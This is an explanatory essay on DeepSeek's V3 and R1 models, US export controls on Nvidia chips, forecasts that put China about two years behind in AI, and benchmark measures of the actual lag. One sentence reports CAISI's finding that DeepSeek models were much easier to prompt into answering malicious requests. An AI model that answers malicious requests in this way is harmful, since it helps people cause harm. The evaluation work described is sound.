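# The DeepSeek surprise and compute-based estimates of Chinese AI capability

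## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the chip controls around them

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, released two language models that were much closer to the best American models than many people outside China had expected. V3, a general-purpose model, came out on 26 December 2024. R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The releases are therefore relevant to compute-based estimates, a common way of judging how capable a rival country's AI is, or will be, from the chips it can obtain.

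### Chips, training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. A large model does billions of multiplications and additions for each word it reads or writes. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. "Compute" means this work or the hardware that does it. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

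Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, chips repeatedly run text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust its parameters slightly. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters to answer people's requests without changing them. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Each chip does part of the job and must keep exchanging results with the others, so slow links can leave fast chips idle. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, but the total grows with the number of users.

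Analysts came to treat compute as a measure of capability partly because more of it has reliably produced better models, and partly because outsiders can count it. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divides the sources of AI progress into compute, algorithms and training data. It cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year while algorithms improved threefold. Outsiders can track chips through sales figures and shipments, whereas a better algorithm can stay inside one company until somebody publishes it. Analysts therefore developed rules of thumb for how much compute a given capability required. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 GPUs for V3, but when the model appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked, in a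 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that such capability was supposed to require a cluster of closer to 16,000.

### The export controls, 2022 to 2025

Governments care about the estimate because AI models can also serve hackers and intelligence agencies. A model that writes software can help find flaws in it, and one that translates and summarises documents can do the same with intercepted messages. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), wrote that China was using advanced computing in military systems for signals intelligence (intercepting communications) and electronic warfare, and to monitor its own citizens. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau warned that AI models themselves could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance tools. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in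 *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, judged that R1 was not capable enough for large-scale autonomous cyberattacks, but that this might change as models improved.

The restrictions on AI chips began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most AI developers use, that it needed a licence to export two chips to China: the A100, then its leading AI chip, and the forthcoming H100. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the company's statement. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule covering chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. The law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second threshold as 600 gigabytes per second.

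A chip could therefore avoid the rule just by having a link speed below the limit. According to CSIS's government sources, officials had assumed that Chinese buyers would fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for them. They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips after manufacture. Each chip has electrical fuses that let the maker switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, required minor re-engineering. Both chips were legal to sell, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts their link speed at 400 gigabytes per second.

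Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until 17 October 2023. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Bureau had by then concluded that China could still buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best. The Bureau described the new test in *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), which it later extended to cover the 2023 rules. The test dropped link speed and required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new limit on performance density, which relates processing power to the size of the chip. The licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so that they could not buy through a foreign subsidiary.

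Most of the new rule was due to take effect in mid-November. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its A100, A800, H100 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

Nvidia responded in November 2023 with the H20, another chip for China derived from the H100. It had fewer processing cores but fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. Nvidia told its investors that the US government began requiring a licence for H20 sales on 9 April 2025, eleven weeks after the release of R1. The government approved sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy again.

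| Nvidia chip | Description | When Chinese firms could buy it without a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Leading AI chip in mid-2022 | Until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | Successor to the A100 | Never |
| A800 | A100 with slower links | Late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H800 | H100 with slower links | Early 2023 to 23 October 2023 |
| H20 | H100 with fewer cores, suited to running models | After November 2023, until 9 April 2025 |

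DeepSeek was founded in May 2023, so it had about five months to buy H800s in its own name before the October 2023 rule stopped new shipments. Its parent company could have started earlier. Chips delivered before the rule stayed in Chinese data centres, and a company that had stocked up could keep training with them.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's parent company is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 and that trades on the predictions of machine-learning models. By 2019 it ranked as China's top hedge fund, according to CSIS. Such funds often run their own data centres, and those that trade at high frequency compete over billionths of a second, so they hire engineers who can make the same hardware run faster. American AI laboratories told CSIS that they recruit from the same industry. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first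 restriction, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites.

Liang set up DeepSeek as a subsidiary to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer had the computing power and research budget to support it from the first day. DeepSeek's technical staff appear to have trained almost entirely in China. Ball writes that by the winter of 2024, AI researchers had respected the company's papers and models for at least a year. It had published V2, the forerunner of V3, that May, but few people in Western politics or finance had heard of the company.

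### What DeepSeek released

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into many small blocks and sends each token through a few of them, so the arithmetic for each token is closer to that of a far smaller model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s. It put the cost at $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

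DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were among the leading American models of 2024 and so part of the frontier, the most capable models publicly released at a given date. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored highest in mathematics among models that do not reason at length, but it trailed both American models on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering.

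R1 is a reasoning model, a newer type of model whose first prominent example was o1, which OpenAI showed in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and along the way it can check a result, abandon an approach and try another. It therefore uses more compute per question than a model that answers straight away, but it does much better on problems in mathematics, programming and science.

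OpenAI had not published its method in any detail, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from the V3 base model and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each question, the model produced 16 answers. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was right (or whether the code passed its tests) and whether the answer had the required format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the average reward for the 16 answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and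 each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without giving it examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer, and it more often checked its work and started over. Its average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To produce R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, including ordinary writing tasks.

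DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. Like V3, R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Ball found that R1 matched o1 or came close on benchmarks for graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming.

The price drew as much attention as the scores. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1, at $15 and $60, VentureBeat reported. These customer prices do not show what either company spent on running its model, let alone on training it.

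### The reaction

V3 impressed specialists at Christmas, but the wider public noticed DeepSeek only after R1. By 26 January 2025 DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT. On 27 January investors sold technology shares because they feared that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, a loss that CSIS puts at more than $600 billion in market value. Within weeks ChatGPT was back ahead in the app rankings and Nvidia had recovered most of the loss.

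Commentators compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 persuaded many Americans that they had fallen behind. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* recalled a belief that American start-ups were two to three years ahead of their Chinese counterparts. In *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Froman (2025) noted that others thought the comparison an overreaction, since the company might have used more chips and money than it had admitted. A few commentators called the results fabricated, but CSIS rejects that outright because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of them.

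On 27 January, President Donald Trump told House Republicans in Florida that the release should be a wake-up call for American industry. On 17 February, Xi Jinping met leading Chinese technology executives, including Liang. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecommunications and chip company Huawei, told Xi at the meeting that he was now less worried about China's shortage of advanced chips.

According to CSIS, which defines the surprise more narrowly than most headlines did, researchers had not expected the laboratory behind V3 and R1 to be Chinese. They did have reason to expect that some laboratory would soon produce results like these, because the cost of a given level of performance had been falling for years and both models fitted that trend.

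## How chip access was turned into a forecast of Chinese capability

Before V3 and R1, American officials and analysts commonly put China about two years behind the United States in AI. Many cited the shortage of chips as a reason, but few explained how it would produce a two-year lag. The full argument takes four inferences, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

### Four inferences from chips to national potential

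1. China can obtain only a limited number of advanced chips. This holds if the export controls work, and if stockpiles, smuggling, chips rented abroad and Chinese-made chips do not make up the shortfall.
2. The largest training run that a Chinese developer can carry out is therefore smaller than an American one. This holds if the developer cannot compensate by using more of the older chips, running them for longer or getting more work out of each.
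3. The resulting model is therefore less capable. This holds if Chinese and American developers get about the same capability from the same compute.
4. China therefore gains less military and economic power from AI. This holds if the quality of a country's best model matters more than how widely its companies and agencies use AI.

In October 2022, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described four barriers through which US officials tried to restrict China's chip supply: China could not buy the best AI chips, use American software to design its own, buy American machines to make them, or buy American parts to build such machines. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reported that American companies designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, and concluded that losing these chips could endanger China's future as an AI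 superpower. It inferred this risk to national power directly from the loss of chips, without an intermediate estimate of training runs or models.

An earlier ban had already given reason to doubt that the barriers would hold. In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. *Choking off* recounts that shell companies kept buying them and that China's National University of Defense Technology built new supercomputers with the banned chips.

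Estimating the size of a training run from the chips available is partly arithmetic. A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the time it runs and the share of its speed that the developer manages to use. A buyer of slower chips can raise the other factors, but this takes more money, time or engineering work. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chair of a national commission on AI and security that reported in 2021, reasoned this way in July 2024. According to the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024), he estimated that American chips had two to three times the performance of the best chips China could get, and expected the gap to grow to five times the next year and ten times after that. He thought Chinese companies could match American training runs only by spending enormous sums or by stealing or copying the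 technology.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* attributes this increase to training on H800s instead of H100s.

Analysts relied on scaling laws to infer capability from compute. These laws describe the regular improvement in a model's predictions as developers add compute and data. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former White House adviser on AI, traces the chip controls to a small team in the Biden administration that took these laws seriously early on. The administration then made compute an official stand-in for capability. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for OpenAI's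 GPT-4. A January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports used the same number to define the frontier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as keeping a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind.

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supported using compute as a trigger for scrutiny but pointed out its weakness. Compute is an input, but any harm comes from a model's capabilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

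The final inference, from models to national power, had support among American and Chinese leaders. *Choking off* reports that both saw AI as critical to military and economic competition, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" was meant to give its armed forces the best commercial AI. But in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy can predict long-term growth better than its ability to invent, because turning an invention into higher productivity is a long and uncertain process. If he is right, even a perfect estimate of China's best model would be a poor guide to China's potential.

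### The forecasts, 2022 to January 2025

Scharre's report contains the most explicit forecast based on chips. He imagined a developer who could never buy a chip better than the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, and estimated the cost of keeping up by using more of them. A frontier model that cost about $280 million to train in 2024 would cost this developer about $1 billion, nearly four times as much. The gap would grow to five times in 2025 and roughly ten times by 2027, so the developer would soon have to give up on matching the frontier.

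Scharre assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for any given capability every 8.4 months, and that Chinese developers could use those algorithms too. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a fourfold penalty in about 17 months and a tenfold penalty in about 28. Scharre concluded that developers cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by two to three years, which fits the penalty he expected for 2027. His figures for 2024 imply a lag closer to a year and a half for a company with an American-sized budget.

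Scharre also attached conditions to his headline number. The controls had to be "maximally effective", and he warned that Chinese companies might smuggle chips, rent them through cloud providers or restructure themselves to get around the rules. He thought the immediate effect of the controls was probably marginal, partly because Chinese firms had already bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a much newer design than the A100, so V3 is not a fair test of what Scharre predicted for a developer without such chips.

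Schmidt made the same kind of argument more loosely. In October 2023, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he said China was "a couple years behind" because it had lost access to the best chips and lacked training data in Chinese. He also predicted that China would win in the end. By May 2024 his estimate was two or three years, "an eternity" in his world, and Analytics India Magazine reported that he considered the chip shortage China's biggest obstacle. At Aspen that July, two months after DeepSeek published V2, he gave no number of years, but he said that only Alibaba and ByteDance were training large models on a significant scale in China and that the start-ups were struggling.

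Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had better access to the facts. *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’* (Le, 2024) reported his view that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind". Tsai said OpenAI had leapt ahead of the rest of the industry, and that the export controls had hurt Alibaba's business of renting out computing power. But he was describing one large company's experience, and he did not derive the two-year estimate from a number of chips.

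In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that America was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would deny it the most advanced technology. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) reported this in the context of AI and supercomputing, but a longer quotation in The Washington Times (2023) shows she had just been talking about America's lead in semiconductor design. She may have meant chips alone, so her remark is weak evidence of what the government believed about Chinese models.

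Other forecasters reached similar numbers without relying mainly on chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (June 2023) that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. They took the figure from Chinese researchers they had spoken to, and supported it with the poor reception of Baidu's chatbot, Chinese laboratories' reliance on foreign research, and the burden of censorship. They discussed chips later in their argument, reporting that of the Chinese models whose hardware they could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones.

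In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding also measured how long Chinese laboratories took to match OpenAI's GPT-3 on various benchmarks after its release. The gap was one and a half to two years. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the Chinese models appeared by about mid-2022, before the United States restricted any AI chips. Chip controls therefore could not explain that lag. Later forecasters gave a similar figure and cited the chip shortage, but their agreement with earlier estimates did not show that chips were the cause.

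| Date | Forecaster | American lead | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ding | 1.5 to 2 years | Release dates and benchmarks |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 2 or 3 years | Chinese researchers' opinions |
| October 2023 | Schmidt | A couple of years | Chips and training data |
| December 2023 | Raimondo | A couple of years, perhaps only in chip design | None given |
| March 2024 | Scharre | 2 to 3 years, if the controls held | Cost of older chips, offset by better algorithms |
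| April 2024 | Tsai | Possibly 2 years | OpenAI's progress, with chips as a factor |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2 or 3 years | Chips |

Two of these people had changed their tone before V3 appeared. In November 2024 Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was now falling behind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) quotes him as saying that experts had expected to constrain China's hardware, "and it worked for a while", but that Chinese firms now seemed to have assembled enough chips. He had revised his view of how many chips China could get but still assumed that chips decide the outcome. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he instead said he had abandoned his estimate of two to two and a half years because new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, rivalled the best American ones. He did not mention DeepSeek in the excerpt.

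Raimondo revised her view in an interview that The Wall Street Journal published on 22 December, four days before V3 was released. According to Asia Times, she called export controls "speed bumps" and said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". The two-year figure persisted after both revisions. Brian Chau (2025) recalled it as the accepted view in Washington in his essay *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington*, excerpted in his newsletter From the New World.

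### Epoch AI's compute trend

In January 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate that seemed to give the two-year figure stronger support. Epoch compared the compute used to train leading language models in China with the compute used elsewhere, using data from its database of AI models as of 7 January, between the releases of V3 and R1.

Epoch started with 2,361 models and removed those without a date or an estimate of training compute. It divided the rest by whether any of a model's developers was headquartered in China. From each group it kept the models that, at release, ranked among the group's top ten so far by training compute. Epoch then narrowed the list to language models and models that combine language with other kinds of data, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. To find the growth rates, it fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, where a straight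 line means that compute multiplies by the same factor every year. It allowed each line to bend or jump once if that fitted the data better.

The Chinese trend line bends in October 2021, after which compute grows 2.9-fold a year. The line for other countries has no bend and grows 4.8-fold a year. At 2.9-fold growth, China would need about two years to reach the level other countries had reached in January 2025. An alternative Chinese line, with a jump in April 2021 and 3.5-fold growth afterwards, reduces this to about a year and a half. The two versions scored almost equally well on Epoch's statistical criterion. When Epoch followed only the largest model in each group instead of the top ten, growth was 3.1-fold a year for China and 4.2-fold for other countries, so the gap was still widening, but more slowly.

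If two years of growth at 2.9-fold a year would close the gap, the others were using about 8.4 times as much compute (2.9 × 2.9). The alternative version implies a factor of about 6.5.

Epoch's two-year figure also depends on the direction of the comparison. It is the time China would take to reach the others' current level. On the same trend lines, the others had passed China's January 2025 level only about 1.4 years earlier, because their compute had been growing faster. People usually measure capability lags backward in this way, from the release of an American model to the release of a Chinese model that matches it, so those lags are not directly comparable with Epoch's two years.

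Epoch AI measured compute, not capability. Readers who took its figure to mean that Chinese models were two years behind had to assume that Chinese developers got the same capability from each unit of compute as their competitors. A Chinese developer that used compute more efficiently could have been two years behind in compute but much less in performance. Epoch AI later estimated that the capability lag had averaged seven months since 2023.

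Eleven important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no published compute estimate, so Epoch estimated their compute from their benchmark scores. Those estimates assume a relation between compute and capability, so they cannot be independent evidence for it. Epoch reported that including the eleven models barely changed the result. It also acknowledged that its coverage of Chinese models might be less complete, although it thought the problem was small for the largest ones.

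The trend also does not isolate the effect of the export controls. It records the compute that developers are known or estimated to have used, which may be less than they could obtain. The slower Chinese pace began in October 2021, a year before the general rule on chips, so something other than the controls must explain at least its beginning.

### The signs before V3 and R1

DeepSeek itself had given outsiders a good deal of evidence about its capability. V2's low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies, and in November 2024 DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online. In an opinion article for Institutional Investor, the consultant Angelo Calvello counted more than ten papers that DeepSeek had published before its R1 paper. The company had also been presenting its research on social media since October 2023.

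The general press covered some of this. Calvello quotes a Bloomberg writer who reported in mid-2024 that DeepSeek's programming model, Coder V2, had impressed the technology world. Its developers claimed that it beat competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite the American chip restrictions. Around the same time, the chief scientist of an American start-up told the Financial Times that the unusual design of a DeepSeek model let it perform about as well as Meta's Llama 3, GPT-4 and a smaller Claude model for less money. These reports bore directly on the premise that the same compute produces the same capability everywhere. Analysts could check them, since anybody could download and test the models.

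The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* adds several more signs. In 2023, Chinese media ran admiring profiles of DeepSeek that described its ambition to build artificial general intelligence and its large new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote about the company several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing power, more than any other Chinese city. These signs are much weaker evidence than DeepSeek's models, because many start-ups have admiring profiles and generous local governments, and an analyst relying on such signs would have had many companies to follow.

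In July 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. An analyst could reasonably have taken this as support for the compute-based estimate. Liang was right that chips constrained his company, but his remark did not show how good a model it could build under that constraint.

Accounts differ on who was surprised. In a podcast that the Hoover Institution (2025) recorded that July, the political scientist Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of the AI faculty at Stanford, who had followed the company for a couple of years. Her host, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, said that people from American AI companies at a meeting in southern California had not been surprised, but that she and other China specialists had. The Cipher Brief article, however, reports that DeepSeek surprised many of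 the leading American AI developers, as well as senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Both accounts can be true of different people. A researcher who read DeepSeek's papers would have known that the company was good, while an executive at the same firm might never have heard of it. People could also have expected a strong model and still been startled by the reported cost. But all this testimony dates from after the event, when it is easy to claim to have seen it coming. Schmidt's list of serious Chinese developers is better evidence because he gave it beforehand. It omitted DeepSeek, even though he was well connected in the industry and the government.

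The existing knowledge seems to have reached Washington slowly. Chau wrote that he never heard DeepSeek mentioned there in 2024. According to the Cipher Brief article, one explanation for the delay at the intelligence agencies is that they treat contact with American companies as a form of intelligence collection, so their analysts must go through a lot of bureaucracy before they can approach a company.

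The agencies' conclusions about DeepSeek are not public. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, but that does not show that anyone had assessed its significance. The Cipher Brief article infers from the policymakers' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to issue a warning. That is plausible, but policymakers would have been just as surprised if a warning had never reached them or if they had dismissed it. Zegart did not explain how she knew that the CIA was caught by surprise. Without the classified assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies based their estimates on chips, DeepSeek's published work or something else.

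## Measuring how far the forecast missed

The forecasters expressed China's lag in years, but AI models' test scores are usually percentages. To check the forecasts, an analyst has to find when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model of a given day, then count the months between the two dates. This is difficult because newer models have often been tested on different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from older ones, since a benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly.

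### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which draws on item response theory, developed by educational testers to compare students who had taken different exams. A model earns a high score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch doesn't know the models' capabilities or the benchmarks' difficulty in advance, so it estimates both together, along with how steeply scores on each benchmark rise as models improve. It can place the benchmarks on one scale because the sets of benchmarks that different models took overlap. If one model took benchmarks A and B and another took B and C, their results on B make A and C comparable.

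Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so 20 points correspond to roughly 14 months of American progress.

Epoch AI measures the Chinese lag by comparing the best Chinese model on each day with the earlier leading American model that had reached the same score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier during this period was American.

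R1 scored 139.3 on this index and o1 scored 142.3, so DeepSeek's description of R1 as "on par" with o1 was slightly generous. R1 did beat the 135.3 scored by o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. R1 came out 130 days later, a lag of just over four months, which is in line with Epoch's minimum. This method tends to overstate the lag because it doesn't account for how far R1 scored above o1-preview. If American capability had risen steadily between o1-preview and o1, it would have passed R1's level in late October or early November, less than three months before R1 came out. The scores are uncertain, however, and Epoch's range for R1, 136.9 to 141.2, overlaps with the ranges for both OpenAI models.

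V3 is harder to place because Epoch gives it the same score, 136.5, as the improved version that DeepSeek released in March 2025, which may overstate the original's capability. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* uses a simpler average of four benchmarks, with the best result of the period set to 100. On that measure, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, which would put V3 about seven months behind.

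Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in. In its data through December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 2.2 points below o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, and Epoch wrote that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. In its May 2026 data, the gap is 0.8 points, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. Such revisions can change the estimated lag by months even if no one releases a new model.

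### The size of the error

The average lag of seven months is less than a third of the two years that most forecasters gave. But the lag changed over time, so it is fairer to compare each forecast with the lag at its own date. When Joe Tsai of Alibaba said "possibly two years" in April 2024, the lag was near its maximum of 14 months, so his estimate was about ten months too long. Eric Schmidt's estimate of two or three years, from May 2024, was ten to 22 months too long. Anyone who still believed the lag was two years when R1 came out was wrong by about 20 months. Half of that error arose after Tsai spoke, because the Chinese laboratories caught up quickly in the second half of 2024 while the conventional estimate stayed at two years.

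Epoch's two-year compute lag is the time Chinese models would need to reach the frontier's current level of compute. The capability lag is instead how long ago the frontier was at the level Chinese models have reached now. Measured the same way, the compute lag was about 17 months in January 2025. The capability lag was therefore about ten months shorter than the compute lag using the seven-month average, and about 13 months shorter using R1. Better algorithms, distillation and undisclosed compute could each explain part of this difference. Benchmarks may also overstate the difference, if Chinese models do better on them than on other work.

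### How CAISI estimates capability

The best evidence on that last possibility comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI also uses item response theory, but it works with individual tasks where Epoch works with whole benchmarks. CAISI (2026) gives the formula for the probability that model *i* solves task *j*:

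p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_i is the model's capability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's capability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

CAISI observes only which tasks each model solved, so it has to infer the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties from those results. Suppose two models attempt 100 equally difficult tasks, and the first solves 73 and the second 27. The first model must be about one unit above the tasks' difficulty and the second about one unit below it, so they are two units apart. With many models and tasks of unequal difficulty, a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

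CAISI then converts the units into points, scaled so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The two models in the example would be about 350 points apart. Among real models, CAISI gave 800 points to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 999 to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

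To convert the score gap into months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits one straight line through the successive best American models and another through the successive best Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which is a strong simplification for DeepSeek's models, since they have tended to be good at mathematics and mediocre at programming.

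### DeepSeek's models on CAISI's tests

CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It tested R1, its May 2025 update, R1-0528, and V3.1, released that August. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to prompt into answering malicious requests, but that finding concerns safeguards and doesn't measure the capability lag.

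The individual scores, which CAISI republished in a later evaluation, are less one-sided. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, all three DeepSeek models scored within three percentage points of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics and, narrowly, in graduate-level science, but trailed GPT-5 in both. The gap was wider on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in published software. R1 solved 25% of the problems, R1-0528 45% and V3.1 55%, compared with 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Opus 4. DeepSeek more than doubled its score in seven months but was still behind. R1's score is a poor measure of its lag at release, because both American models came out months later.

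DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks. Two were held-out, meaning that their questions are not public and a model cannot have trained on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which the benchmark's owners call "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen the puzzles. The table gives percentage scores on all the benchmarks except the cyber one.

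| Benchmark | Subject | Public questions? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
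| PortBench | Software | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |

An analyst who saw only the first five rows would have judged V4 Pro equal to Opus 4.6 or slightly better. On the two held-out tests, V4 Pro scored 16 and 17 points lower than Opus 4.6.

### Why the tests disagree

Part of the explanation is that the mathematics tests had become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, a better model can't lead by more than 10 percentage points.

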